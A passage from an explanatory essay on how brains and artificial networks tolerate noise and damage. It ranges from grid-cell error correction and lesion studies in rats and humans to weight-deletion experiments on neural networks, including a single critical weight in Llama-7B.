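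Even if studies agreed on the average correlation, it would not show how much harm shared noise does, because that depends on which cells share it. Suppose one group of neurons fires more when an object moves left, another fires more when it moves right, and the brain judges direction from the difference between them. Noise that raises both groups equally cancels out, but noise that raises the first and lowers the second looks exactly like leftward movement, and adding more cells with the same noise does not help. A correlation of the second kind could be as small as 0.001, which would be very hard to measure, and still limit the population to the accuracy of 1,000 independent cells.

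Averaging also does not correct a mistake in how the brain combines its signals. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argue that in complex tasks such mistakes cause more of the variation in behaviour than noise does. In their example, a politician pays two polling companies, one that asks 900 people a week and one that asks 100. If true approval is steady at 60%, an estimate that weights the polls by their size is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points. A plain average of the two is off by about 2.6, although it adds no noise of its own. In a simulated network that located an object by sight and hearing, the effect of independent noise in the output neurons faded as the network grew. When the network gave too much weight to the less reliable sense, the extra error remained however many neurons it had. Because this argument rests on models, it does not establish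 how much of the variation in real behaviour comes from bad weighting, but it does mean that a variable response is poor evidence of noisy cells.

### Error correction in grid cells

Averaging also takes many cells. If the noise is independent between cells, cutting the typical error tenfold takes a hundred times as many. A better code can achieve the same reduction with far fewer cells, and the grid code is the best candidate for such a code in the brain.

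A grid cell fires when an animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced places. Grid cells come in groups, called modules, and each module has its own spacing, so a single module indicates only where the animal is within one repeat of the pattern. Suppose a track is 12 metres long and four modules have spacings of 3, 4, 5 and 7 metres. At the 7-metre mark, their values are the remainders after dividing 7 by each spacing, which are 1, 3, 2 and 0. If noise changes the third value from 2 to 4, no position on the track fits all four modules. The 7-metre mark still fits three of them and no other position fits more than two, so a circuit that picks the best fit recovers the right answer. This correction is possible because the four modules could distinguish 420 positions and the track has only 12, which leaves most combinations of values unused.

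Real modules vary continuously, and noise shifts all of them a little, but the same principle applies. A decoding circuit adds up the modules' support for each position and chooses the position with the most. The probability of choosing a wrong position falls exponentially with the number of modules, so roughly doubling that number cuts the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million.

The explanation so far assumes that the circuit that picks the best fit works perfectly. In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) distinguish error correction, in which perfect parts repair a damaged state, from fault-tolerant computation, in which the parts that make the repairs are as faulty as the rest. The brain needs fault-tolerant computation because all its parts are faulty. Zlokapa and colleagues adapted the grid code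 so that a network computes on the coded signal and corrects it at every step, even though every neuron that does the correcting is noisy.

The central result is a theorem about networks in which each neuron's output carries random noise with standard deviation σ, each synapse fails with probability p, and no neuron has more than a fixed number of synapses. If σ and p are both below certain limits, such a network can carry out any logical calculation with as small a risk of error as its designer likes, and the number of neurons grows only slightly faster than the number of logical steps. The threshold is sharp for the same reason as in von Neumann's voting scheme. If a group of neurons acting as a single logic gate errs less than about 9% of the time, further layers of correction reduce the errors, but above that rate the construction fails.

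The theorem establishes that the limits are above zero, and Zlokapa and colleagues estimated their values using simulations and approximate calculations. A simulated network that multiplied two-bit numbers needed about as many neurons as the theory predicted. The grid code alone, with the roughly ten modules found in mammals, tolerated too little noise to be realistic. They therefore added repetition, since each module in the brain contains thousands of cells with the same spacing. With 3,000 copies, the limits rose to about σ = 1.4 and p = 0.7.

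The claim about the brain is an extrapolation. Zlokapa and colleagues took σ = 0.5 and p = 0.5 from earlier experiments, on a scale where a neuron's output runs from 0 to 1, and noted that these values fall within the limits. They say only experiments could establish whether the brain computes this way.

The margin is smaller than it looks. If release in a living animal is as rare as 10%, a single synapse fails 90% of the time, which exceeds the 70% limit, although a connection with five such contacts would stay within it. The assumption that noise is independent matters more. Noise of σ = 1.4 has a variance of 1.96, which averaging over 3,000 independent copies reduces to 0.00065. Even with σ = 0.5, a variance of 0.25, a correlation of 0.1 among the copies would leave 0.025 after averaging, about 40 times too much. By this rough calculation, the correlation would have to stay below about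 0.002. The network's connections were also designed to perform logic, whereas the evidence for the grid code in animals concerns how they represent their position.

### Circuits that feed back on themselves

Cortical neurons mostly receive input from other cortical neurons, so an error can loop back to where it started. Nolte and colleagues studied this in a detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They ran the model, saved its exact state and restarted it twice from there with different random numbers for the noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as in two unrelated runs.

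Noise started this divergence, and the network amplified it. When the experimenters switched off all randomness and added a single extra spike to one neuron, the whole network still took a completely different course. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to tiny changes chaos. Unreliable synapses were the most important source of noise in the model.

Nolte and colleagues then gave the model a realistic input, based on recorded responses to whisker movements. Runs with different noise still diverged, but some neurons now fired within milliseconds of the same times on every trial, and a few were almost perfectly reliable. This reliability depended on the rest of the network as well as the input, which supplied only 7% of the connections onto neurons in the cortical layer that received most of it. When the experimenters kept the input but replaced the rest of the network's response with activity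 recorded without any input, most of the neurons lost their reliability. The loops that amplified the noise therefore also helped spread the reliable response.

This was a simulation with identical input on each trial, so it gives an upper limit on reliability. It still undermines the inference that unpredictable background activity makes computation unreliable, because a stimulus produced consistent spikes in part of the network even though the two restarted runs differed in nearly every detail.

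### Three glasses of whisky

All these remedies work best when cells err independently. Von Neumann also asked about a disturbance that reaches every cell at once. According to McCulloch's *The Stability of Biological Systems*, von Neumann knew that three glasses of whisky or three cups of coffee were enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and he asked why he could still think, speak and walk after drinking them.

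Averaging cannot remove a shift common to all the neurons. Such a shift has a correlation of 1 between cells, so the formula gives the average a variance of s² whether it covers one neuron or a million.

McCulloch's own answer was a kind of circuit he had designed to keep working when the thresholds of all its neurons shift together. He called such circuits logically stable in *Three of von Neumann's Biological Questions*. In the following example, which follows his rules, two neurons each receive signals A and B and pass their outputs to a third, which should fire only when both signals are present. As the thresholds fall, each neuron fires for one more of the four possible combinations of its inputs.

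| Thresholds | Left neuron fires for | Right neuron fires for | Output neuron fires for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | A without B | left without right | A and B |
| Middle | A or B | exactly one of A and B | exactly one of left and right | A and B |
| Low | everything | anything except A with B | anything except left with right | A and B |

At every level in the table, the changed behaviour of the third neuron cancels the errors of the first two. The output neuron never fires if the thresholds rise one step further, and always fires if they fall one step further. McCulloch identified these limits with coma and convulsion.

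Unlike averaging, which fails when neurons err together, this circuit can fail when one neuron's threshold shifts alone. If only the left neuron shifts from high to middle, B by itself will make the output fire. McCulloch acknowledged that his circuits do not become more reliable from layer to layer when neurons fail at random regardless of their input, the case von Neumann had solved. He also offered the design as an answer only if brains contain such circuits. Moreover, alcohol is unlikely to shift every threshold by exactly one step.

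Feedback needs less precision. Suppose inhibitory cells remove 9 units of drive for each 1-unit rise in activity. A drug that adds 10 units of drive then raises activity by only 1 unit, because the inhibition removes the other 9. This feedback corrects a shift shared by many cells without any cell identifying the cause. However, a drug that also weakens the inhibitory cells will weaken the correction.

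A balance between excitation and inhibition also helps, because disturbances that raise both largely cancel out. If a neuron receives 100 units of excitation and 95 of inhibition, its net drive is 5. Raising excitation alone by 20% increases the net drive to 25, whereas raising both by 20% increases it only to 6. Nolte and colleagues came close to testing this in their simulation by varying the calcium level, which changes release at synapses throughout the network. As calcium rose towards the level that best matched living animals, spike timing became much more reliable. Balance protected the circuit only over a limited range, however. Above that level the network began to produce all-or-nothing bursts, and earlier work with the same model had found that it could no longer tell stimuli apart.

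Homeostasis is a slower process in which neurons adjust their channels and synapses to bring their average activity back to its usual level. Many of these adjustments take hours or days, which is too slow to explain how people can still walk after drinking, but they could help the brain cope with lasting changes.

In the same conference abstracts, Marder describes the closest equivalent of the whisky experiment in living tissue. Her group changed the temperature, acidity or potassium level of a small circuit that generates a rhythm in the crab's digestive system. Each of these changes affects all the cells together. The rhythm withstood large changes in every animal, even though important circuit properties differ two- to sixfold between individuals. Under extreme conditions it crashed, in ways that revealed these differences. A biological circuit can therefore survive a disturbance that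 affects all its cells at once, but producing a rhythm is simpler than thinking. Von Neumann's standard was also fairly low, since a person who can still talk and walk after three whiskies may react slowly and drive badly.

### Is the noise useful?

Some researchers think that the brain benefits from noise, and the clearest case involves a threshold. Suppose that a neuron fires when its input exceeds 1 and that a weak signal supplies 0.9. Without noise, the neuron never fires, so the signal is lost. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the neuron fires 37% of the time when the signal is present and almost never when it is absent. With a standard deviation of 1, it fires 46% of the time with the signal and 16% without it, so a spike is much weaker evidence of the signal. Moderate noise improves detection but more noise worsens it, an effect called stochastic resonance. Experimenters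 have found versions of it in crayfish, in paddlefish that hunt by electric sense, and in human balance.

Rusakov and colleagues point out that lowering a neuron's threshold would work better than adding noise. In their model, a little noise made a nearly silent cell fairly reliable, but making the cell more excitable produced still more reliable spikes. When the input is already above the threshold, noise only causes missed spikes. The best policy would therefore be to remove as much noise as possible and then set the threshold correctly. They add that a brain may be unable to do this, because learning keeps changing synaptic strengths and cell excitability. Noise would then help a cell respond when its threshold is too high.

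Lengler and colleagues make a broader claim, that predictable behaviour in a network depends on variety among its parts. They simulated one network of identical neurons with perfect synapses and another of varied neurons with unreliable synapses. The second network needed fewer incoming spikes to respond, and it responded sooner. Neurons in the first network tended to fire together, and this synchrony grew with each stage when the researchers linked several populations in a chain. The second network resisted this synchrony, so variety reduced the shared errors that averaging cannot remove.

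This is good evidence for variety among neurons but weaker evidence for failing synapses. When Lengler and colleagues made the synapses perfectly reliable but kept the neurons varied, the network became only slightly more synchronised. They also cite simulations by Mejias and Longtin in which varied thresholds made neurons more synchronised in networks without inhibition.

Noise may also be useful in learning. Neftci, Pedroni and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines*, trained artificial spiking networks whose connections failed at random. The failures discouraged the network from relying too heavily on particular connections and let it sample different possible interpretations of an input. It misread 4.4% of handwritten digits, fewer than earlier spiking networks trained without labelled examples. Engineers can therefore use random failure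 to help a network learn, but this doesn't establish that the brain uses it for the same purpose.

Unreliable synapses could be useful because they save energy, even if noise doesn't improve any computation. Releasing transmitter takes a lot of energy, and a neuron that receives about 1,000 inputs has only one output, so most of the incoming information is lost anyway. Rusakov and colleagues report calculations in which the information carried per release is greatest when release probabilities lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the range that experimenters observe. On this account, a synapse that fails half the time saves energy while losing little information. Saving energy doesn't explain why the effect of a successful release also varies so much, since that variation saves no transmitter.

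## What happens to the brain when parts of it are lost?

Averaging and error correction help the brain cope with cells that misfire occasionally, but a stroke or an operation removes cells permanently. The outcome then depends on where those cells were, how quickly they were lost and how long afterwards the patient is tested. The belief that the brain degrades gracefully under such damage owes much to the American psychologist Karl Lashley, who spent the 1920s looking for the place in the cortex where rats store a learned habit.

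Lashley trained rats on a maze until they made ten runs in a row without an error. He waited ten days, retrained them to check their memory, and then removed part of the cortex. After another ten days he retrained them and counted the errors. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, he concluded that the location of the damage was unimportant and its size critical, particularly in difficult mazes. He called the effect of size "mass action" and the interchangeability of areas "equipotentiality". No rat that lost less than 10% of its cortex showed a significant loss of the maze habit, and serious loss was rare when less than 15% was removed.

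*Mass Function and Equipotentiality* (Thomas, 1970) reanalysed Lashley's published scores and lesion diagrams, sorting the rats with smaller lesions by the location of the damage as well as its size. The region that mattered was the parieto-occipital cortex, towards the back of the brain.

| Cortex removed | Place of the lesion | Rats | More errors after surgery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5–4.9% | Parieto-occipital | 5 | No |
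| 6.1–8.7% | Mainly elsewhere | 5 | No, fewer |
| 9.7–11.0% | Entirely parieto-occipital | 5 | Yes |
| 11.6–14.9% | Included parieto-occipital | 5 | Yes |
| 11.6–14.9% | Parietal with frontal or temporal | 4 | Yes |
| 11.6–14.9% | Little or no parieto-occipital | 4 | No significant difference |

Some of Lashley's rats lost as much as 31% of the cortex and still made few errors, but their lesions had largely spared the parietal region. Lesion size also mattered, since a 5% lesion in the critical region did no measurable harm. The groups are tiny. With four rats, the statistical test can detect only a near-complete separation between the scores before and after surgery, so the last row is weak evidence that those rats were unharmed.

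In 1930, Walter Hunter offered another explanation for mass action. A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements, and a larger lesion is likely to take away more of these senses. On this view, the rats withstood small lesions because of degeneracy: they could still use their remaining senses, so the brain tissue need not be interchangeable.

Later researchers kept Lashley's finding that a complex habit depends on many areas and that larger lesions usually do more harm, but they rejected the idea that any piece of cortex can stand in for any other. Thomas points out that Lashley never denied that some functions depend on particular areas of the brain.

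### A spare copy in the other hemisphere

Lashley waited ten days before testing his rats, so we can't tell from his scores whether they had kept a habit or regained it. Experimenters can now tell the difference by making neurons sensitive to light, which lets them silence a patch of cortex for a second or so and then let it resume activity.

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used this method on mice that had to hold a planned movement in mind. During the wait, neurons in the premotor cortex keep up a pattern of activity that signals which movement is coming. The network quickly restored this pattern after the experimenters silenced the premotor cortex on one side, but not after they silenced both sides. Each hemisphere could also maintain the pattern after the experimenters cut the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that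 joins the two. The mouse therefore has a copy of its plan in each hemisphere, and an intact copy can repair the other.

A follow-up study, *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021), shows how well the repair works. In the task, a mouse uses its whiskers to feel where a pole is, waits 1.7 seconds, then licks left or right for water. Silencing one side lowered correct choices from 83.9% to 77.3% across 27 mice. Guessing would give 50%, so the mice lost about a fifth of their advantage over chance.

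Individual mice varied widely around this average. In some, each hemisphere kept its signal while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also wiped out the signal in the right, and neither recovered, although silencing the right had little effect on the left. The pole touched the right whiskers, which send signals to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere became dominant. All these mice stored the choice in both hemispheres, but the second copy helped only when the disturbance couldn't spread to it. One hemisphere can repair the other only if they are connected, and the same connections can spread the damage. Chen and colleagues' models suggest that the brain manages this by changing the strength of the connection according to the state of activity in each hemisphere.

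### Learning to do without

The premotor network recovered in under two seconds, which leaves little time for learning. *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, by Sato, Itokazu and colleagues, describes a slower kind of recovery. Each hemisphere mainly controls eye movements towards the opposite side. The researchers trained mice to look towards a light, and on some trials silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere for the first second after the light came on. The table gives the share of trials on which the mice responded within that second.

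| Test | Mice | Without silencing | With silencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day, one side | 8 | 40.4% | 7.1% |
| About six days later, one side | 8 | 52.7% | 44.5% |
| First day, one side | 4 | 52.1% | 10.3% |
| About four days later, one side | 4 | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| After that recovery, both sides | 4 | 66.7% | 18.9% |

The last row shows that the untouched hemisphere had taken over the movement, since silencing it as well brought the deficit back. Sato and colleagues also recorded 415 movement-related neurons in that hemisphere. The number favouring movements towards their own side rose from 18 to 69, while the number favouring the opposite side fell from 78 to 40. No cells had died, so practice can produce this kind of recovery without the inflammation and growth factors that follow a real injury.

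Recovery after brain damage can therefore mix three processes. In immediate tolerance, performance never drops because the lost part was spare. In rerouting, an intact circuit that can already do the job takes over or repairs the signal, as in the premotor experiment. In relearning, surviving circuits change through practice, which took days in Sato's mice and often takes months in people after a stroke.

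Relearning does not always restore the original movements. *Combining robotic training and inactivation of the healthy hemisphere* describes mice with a stroke in the part of the cortex that controls the forelimb. Robotic training combined with temporary silencing of the healthy hemisphere restored their pre-stroke movement patterns. The healthy side therefore hindered recovery in these mice, whereas in Sato's mice it was the source of recovery. *Reopening Motor Learning Windows* (2026) reports that in people, too, heavy reliance on the undamaged hemisphere tends to go with poorer recovery. The healthy side may interfere, or patients with worse damage may just have nothing else to rely on.

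### Living with one hemisphere

The most striking evidence that the human brain is robust comes from hemispherectomy, an operation in which surgeons remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to stop epilepsy that drugs cannot control. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports on six people aged 20 to 31 who had the operation between the ages of three months and 11 years. On a scale where the population average is 100, they scored 91 to 118 for verbal comprehension and 72 to 95 for perceptual reasoning. People who have had the operation also typically have weakness on one side of the body and blindness in half of the visual field, though some of this may improve.

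Kliemann and colleagues scanned the six at rest and compared them with six matched volunteers and a database of 1,482 healthy people. Regions that normally rise and fall in activity together still did so in the remaining hemisphere. But in four of the six, the links between different networks of regions were stronger than in at least 95% of the database. Kliemann and colleagues suggest that this extra integration might help one hemisphere do the work of two.

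The scans are weaker evidence than the test scores. *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere* confirmed the pattern in other patients but also found organised networks in hemispheres that surgeons had disconnected and left in place. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, report the same for the default-mode network. A hemisphere cut off from the rest of the brain can't contribute to what the patient says or does, so a normal-looking network on a scan doesn't show that the tissue is useful to the patient.

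These patients also don't show what would happen if a healthy person suddenly lost a hemisphere. Two of the six had had a stroke around the time of birth, and others had lived with seizures for a year or more, so the good hemisphere may have taken over much of the work before the operation. They were also a selected group, because Kliemann and colleagues recruited high-functioning adults. Caltech's *Patients missing one brain hemisphere show surprisingly intact neural connections* quotes a team member on people with "optimal outcomes". These cases show that one hemisphere can be enough, but not how often it is.

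Younger patients probably recover better, but not always. Many children recover language almost completely after losing the hemisphere that had been dominant for it, whereas adults who lose much of the left hemisphere to a stroke often have lasting trouble with speech. But in one group of six patients, the one who had the operation latest, at 11, had the highest verbal score. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a middle-aged man who was high-functioning six years after surgeons disconnected most of a hemisphere that a massive stroke had destroyed. In rats, damage in the first days of life can leave worse deficits than the same damage a week later, apparently because it disrupts brain development.

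### Small lesions with large effects

Hemispherectomy helps because a faulty part can do more harm than a missing one. In a seizure, many neurons fire together in bursts. The seizure can begin in a small patch of cortex, spread to both hemispheres and cause unconsciousness within seconds, though hardly any cells have died. It spreads through the connections that normally let healthy areas help each other. The brain is clearly brittle during a seizure, although most seizures stop by themselves within minutes.

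A small lesion can do the most damage in the brainstem, the stalk between the brain and the spinal cord. Nearly all commands for voluntary movement pass through the front of the pons, which is part of the brainstem. A stroke there can cause locked-in syndrome, in which the patient is awake and thinking clearly but cannot speak or move anything except the eyes and eyelids. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had the syndrome, dictated a memoir by blinking one eye.

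A lesion further back in the same region can cause coma while leaving the cortex physically intact. In 2016, David Fischer and colleagues compared 12 brainstem lesions that had caused coma with 24 that had not. Ten of the 12 coma-causing lesions included the same small area in the upper pons, but only one of the other 24 did. This area comes close to being a single point of failure for consciousness, although two of the coma patients had lesions that missed it.

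In the cortex, a lesion can destroy one ability and spare most others. Paul Broca's patient Leborgne, who died in 1861, could say little except the syllable "tan" but seemed to understand much of what people said to him. Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe, and modern scans of the preserved brain showed that it extended well below the surface. Damage to the underside of the brain towards the back, usually on the right or on both sides, can leave a person unable to recognise faces, even those of close family, though they can still recognise people by voice. An average of such a patient's scores across fifty abilities would suggest that the brain had degraded gracefully, even though face recognition had collapsed.

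Strokes also destroy brain tissue quickly. Jeffrey Saver estimated in 2006 that when a clot blocks a large artery, the typical untreated patient loses 1.9 million neurons and 14 billion synapses every minute. Over the ten hours such a stroke lasts, that adds up to 1.2 billion neurons, or about 5% of the 22 billion he assumed for the forebrain. People can lose speech or the use of an arm from damage on this scale, even though Kliemann's patients hold conversations with a whole hemisphere missing.

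All neurons also depend on the same blood supply, so redundancy among them can't protect against its failure. If the heart stops, a person loses consciousness in about ten seconds, and widespread cell death follows if circulation doesn't return within minutes.

### Damage that stays hidden

In Parkinson's disease, brain cells die gradually, but the symptoms can seem to appear suddenly. The disease kills neurons in the substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain that supplies the chemical messenger dopamine to circuits controlling movement. Patients notice a tremor or slowness only after many of these neurons have died.

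Spare capacity explains why. Suppose 100 cells each supply one unit of dopamine, movement needs all 100 units, and every cell can double its output if others die. The supply then stays at 100 units until half the cells are gone. After that, each death removes two units instead of one, so the supply is 80 units with 60 cells gone and 60 units with 70 gone. Someone who has lost 45 cells looks as healthy as someone who has lost none, but can lose only five more before the supply falls.

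It is uncertain how many cells real patients have lost when symptoms begin. *Early Degeneration of Both Dopaminergic and Serotonergic Axons* (2016) puts the figure at about 30% and notes that many reviews simply repeat 50%. *Lasting Impact* (2025) gives 48%, and *Levodopa treatment* (2025) gives a range of 30% to 70%. Much of this spread arises because researchers count the cells after death, often many years into the disease, and work backwards to estimate the loss when symptoms began.

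*Predominance of Ferroptotic Cell Death Mechanisms in Substantia Nigra Neurodegeneration* (2026) compared 23 patients with 12 controls. By death, the patients had lost an average of 54% of their dopamine neurons, which extrapolates back to a loss of about 40% at diagnosis. But the loss was not significantly related to how long each patient had been ill, so the loss at diagnosis could have been quite different from 40%. Cell counts may also understate the early damage. The 2016 review cites an estimate that dopamine in one of the neurons' target regions has already fallen by 68% to 82% when symptoms start.

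Part of the suddenness comes from how doctors diagnose the disease. *Parkinson's Disease* (2024), a review, notes that slight abnormalities of movement tend to appear several years before the classic symptoms. There may also be a real transition. *State transitions in the substantia nigra reticulata* reports that in mice gradually losing dopamine, changes of state in a neighbouring region predict when movement problems begin.

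Slow damage gives the brain time to adapt while it is happening. In 2007, Michel Desmurget and colleagues compared strokes with slow-growing tumours in areas important for language or movement. The strokes often left severe deficits, while many of the tumour patients had few or none, even after surgeons removed a large piece of the affected tissue. The comparison is imperfect because some neurons inside a tumour may still work. In animals, though, removing an area in two operations some weeks apart often does less harm than removing it all at once.

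Speed probably matters most for relearning, which takes time and practice, and less for immediate tolerance, which depends on the brain's spare capacity before the injury. Rerouting falls in between, because an existing pathway can take over quickly but often becomes more effective with use. Age affects tolerance as well as learning. The 2024 review estimates that people normally lose roughly 5% to 10% of their dopamine neurons per decade, so an older person has a smaller reserve against further damage.

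### "Is your brain really necessary?"

The most extreme claim for the brain's robustness comes from John Lorber, a paediatrician in Sheffield who studied hydrocephalus, a condition in which fluid builds up inside the brain and presses it against the skull. "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Roger Lewin's 1980 article in *Science* about Lorber's work, centred on a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber said a scan showed that the student had a layer of brain only about a millimetre thick, instead of the normal 4.5 centimetres. He also said that among patients whose skulls were 95% full of fluid, many were severely disabled but half had IQs above 100.

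The size of the student's brain is more in doubt than his ability. If the skull were a sphere with a radius of 7 centimetres, a lining of brain tissue 1 millimetre thick would have a volume of about 60 millilitres. A 5-millimetre lining would have a volume of about 290 millilitres, and a 1-centimetre lining about 530. An error of a few millimetres in reading the scan could therefore change the estimate several-fold, and scans in the 1970s were coarse. Other specialists thought at the time that Lorber had overinterpreted his scans, and critics have since complained that he never published them in enough detail for anyone else to measure.

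A thin layer of brain can also contain far more neurons than its thickness suggests. The cortex, where much of the relevant processing happens, is normally only 2 to 4 millimetres thick, and hydrocephalus does much of its damage to the fibres beneath it. Pressure that builds up slowly from infancy can stretch and flatten tissue without killing all its cells, whereas the same build-up over a few hours can kill an adult.

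Better-documented cases are less spectacular. In 2007, Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, whose skull was mostly full of fluid. His IQ was 75. His case and that of Lorber's student are good evidence that a drastically misshapen brain can support an ordinary life, but nobody counted either man's neurons, so we can't tell from these cases how many neurons a person can do without.

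Both men also reached the medical literature because they were doing so well. The same bias affects most research on brain damage, which relies on patients who survived and were fit enough to be tested. Suppose that of 100 people with a certain lesion, 40 die, 40 are left disabled and 20 recover well. A clinic that sees the survivors a year later will find that a third have recovered well, when the true figure is a fifth. Research on brainstem strokes is probably more biased than most, because so many of these strokes are fatal. There is also some bias the other way, because scans of older people often find small strokes that nobody had noticed, and neurologists rarely see people with lesions like these.

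### "Human Minds are Fragile"

*Human Minds are Fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues the opposite, that small physical changes can transform a person's behaviour. It claims that magnetic interference with the amygdala (a region involved in fear and other emotions) could produce a would-be serial killer, and that removing part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, could produce an extreme utilitarian. Its other example is a small dose of LSD. The post was about proposals to give an artificial intelligence good values by having it simulate a human being, and it warned that a slightly wrong simulation might have very different values from the original.

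Some evidence suggests that damage to the prefrontal cortex can change a person's values. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that six patients with damage there on both sides were unusually willing to endorse harming one person to save several. But they answered most other moral dilemmas much as healthy people did, so the change in their values was far from wholesale.

The claim about the amygdala is much weaker. A commenter who asked for evidence was told that people with amygdala damage are well represented among serial killers. Another commenter objected that this doesn't mean most people with such damage become killers. If one person in a million were a serial killer, one in a thousand had amygdala damage, and half of all serial killers had it, then only one in 2,000 people with the damage would be a serial killer. The best-known patient with almost no amygdala on either side,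 a woman researchers call S.M., shows remarkably little fear and has no history of violence.

The post's examples are changes at particular sites in the brain, or a drug that acts on particular receptors, and someone picked them for their dramatic effects, so they are close to a worst case. A popular reply was that randomly corrupting a computer's memory makes it malfunction too, and that the resilience of brains is the surprising part, but random corruption is an average case. The post doesn't show that a random lesion of the same size would change anyone's morals.

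The effects of disruption also depend on which function is disrupted. A person on LSD may hold bizarre beliefs for hours while still able to walk and talk, and usually recovers. Beliefs and moral judgement could well be easier to disturb than language or movement, and a study that used tests and scans to track recovery from stroke might never detect this. One commenter accepted that damage to certain networks can have extreme consequences. The same commenter pointed out that magnetic stimulation can reliably make a finger twitch or briefly stop a person speaking, but that predictions of how a lesion will affect an individual are still poor, even for well-known conditions.

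## What happens to an artificial network when parts are lost or corrupted?

An experimenter can delete any weight in an artificial network, measure the effect, restore the weight and try another. Neurologists cannot choose where a patient's lesion falls, and no two patients have the same one. Experiments that damage artificial networks became common after the 1980s, when the connectionists, a group of psychologists and computer scientists who modelled thinking with networks of simple units, argued that these networks degrade gracefully, as brains seem to.

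*Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) describes a network that stores an experience by making small changes to many weights. Each memory is spread across many connections that other memories also use, so losing a connection should weaken many memories slightly instead of erasing one.

### Why shared memories survive random damage

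Suppose 1,000 input units, each with a signal of +1 or −1, feed one output unit that should answer +1 or −1. To store a memory, the network multiplies each input signal by the correct answer, divides by 1,000 and adds the result to that connection's weight. When the same input returns, each connection pushes the output towards the correct answer by 1/1,000, for a total push of 1. Each other memory stored in the same weights adds a push unrelated to the correct answer. If there are m other memories and their patterns are random, this interference has a standard deviation of √(m/1,000).

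Suppose an experimenter deletes a fraction p of the connections at random. The correct push falls to 1 − p. The interference also falls, to √((1 − p)m/1,000), because the deleted connections carried some of it. The output is wrong when the interference outweighs the correct push, and how often that happens depends on the ratio of the correct push to the interference, √((1 − p) × 1,000/m).

| Connections removed | Wrong answers with 100 other memories | Wrong answers with 400 other memories |
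|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 80% | 7.9% | 24% |
| 90% | 16% | 31% |

When the network stores 100 other memories, it can lose half its connections and still answer correctly about 99% of the time. This tolerance comes from spare capacity, since the same network storing 400 other memories makes more errors undamaged than it does with 100 other memories and half its connections gone. The calculation also assumes that every connection matters equally, which training doesn't guarantee.

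### Simulated lesions

Early simulations supported the connectionists but also showed that a damaged distributed network can lose one ability and keep another, even when no unit is reserved for either. After some brain injuries, patients have much more trouble identifying animals and plants than tools and furniture. Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, reproduced this pattern in a network with no separate store for living things. They divided its knowledge into what things look like and what they are for. The network's knowledge of living things, like people's, was mostly visual, so damaging the visual units impaired that knowledge most. The patients' difficulty therefore need not mean that the brain stores knowledge of living things in a separate place.

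In *Modeling cognitive deficits following neurodegenerative diseases and traumatic brain injuries* (2016), Lusch, Weholt and colleagues set randomly chosen weights to zero in three larger networks, as a rough model of damaged nerve fibres. The first network read handwritten digits, the second sorted photographs into a thousand kinds of object, and the third judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The top row of the table gives the measured accuracy, and the other rows come from curves the researchers fitted to their results.

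| Weights removed | Digits | Objects | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 55% | 82% |
| 20% | 86% | 17% | 81% |
| 40% | 53% | 2% | 81% |
| 60% | 24% | 0.2% | 61% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.1% | 51% |
| Guessing | 10% | 0.1% | 50% |

The face network lost almost no accuracy until half its weights were gone, then fell to chance as the next fifth were lost. Of the three networks, it withstood the most damage before declining, but it also declined most steeply.

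Plateaus like this are common in networks that pick one answer from a list. The network chooses the answer with the highest score, so damage can shrink the right answer's lead for a long time without changing the choice. Lusch and colleagues followed one handwritten 2, which the intact digit network recognised with near certainty. At around 12% damage the network was noticeably less confident, but it made no mistake until 30%, so its scores gave an earlier warning of the damage than its answers.

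The same amount of damage could have a mild or severe effect, depending on which weights it hit. Removing the largest weights first did roughly the most harm to the digit network, and removing the smallest first did roughly the least. The network could still read 91% of the digits after losing the smallest 69% of its weights. All three networks were trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. This may explain much of their resistance to random damage.

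Small networks can be much more fragile. Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, damaged ten networks of 50 units each, whose connections form loops. Each network had learned to raise its output only when two pulses arrived together. Although the experimenters removed the weakest connections first, the output deteriorated once 14% were gone, and at 20% the networks stopped working properly. Networks of this size probably have few spare connections, and their signals pass through the same connections at every time step, so errors can build up.

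### One weight in seven billion

A large language model is a network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-7B produced gibberish after they deleted just one of its roughly 7 billion weights, even though a model that large would seem to have more spare parts than any network the connectionists built. They then kept that weight and deleted 7,000 of the model's other largest weights.

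| Llama-7B | Mean accuracy on seven tests | Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.7 |
| One critical weight removed | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.1 |

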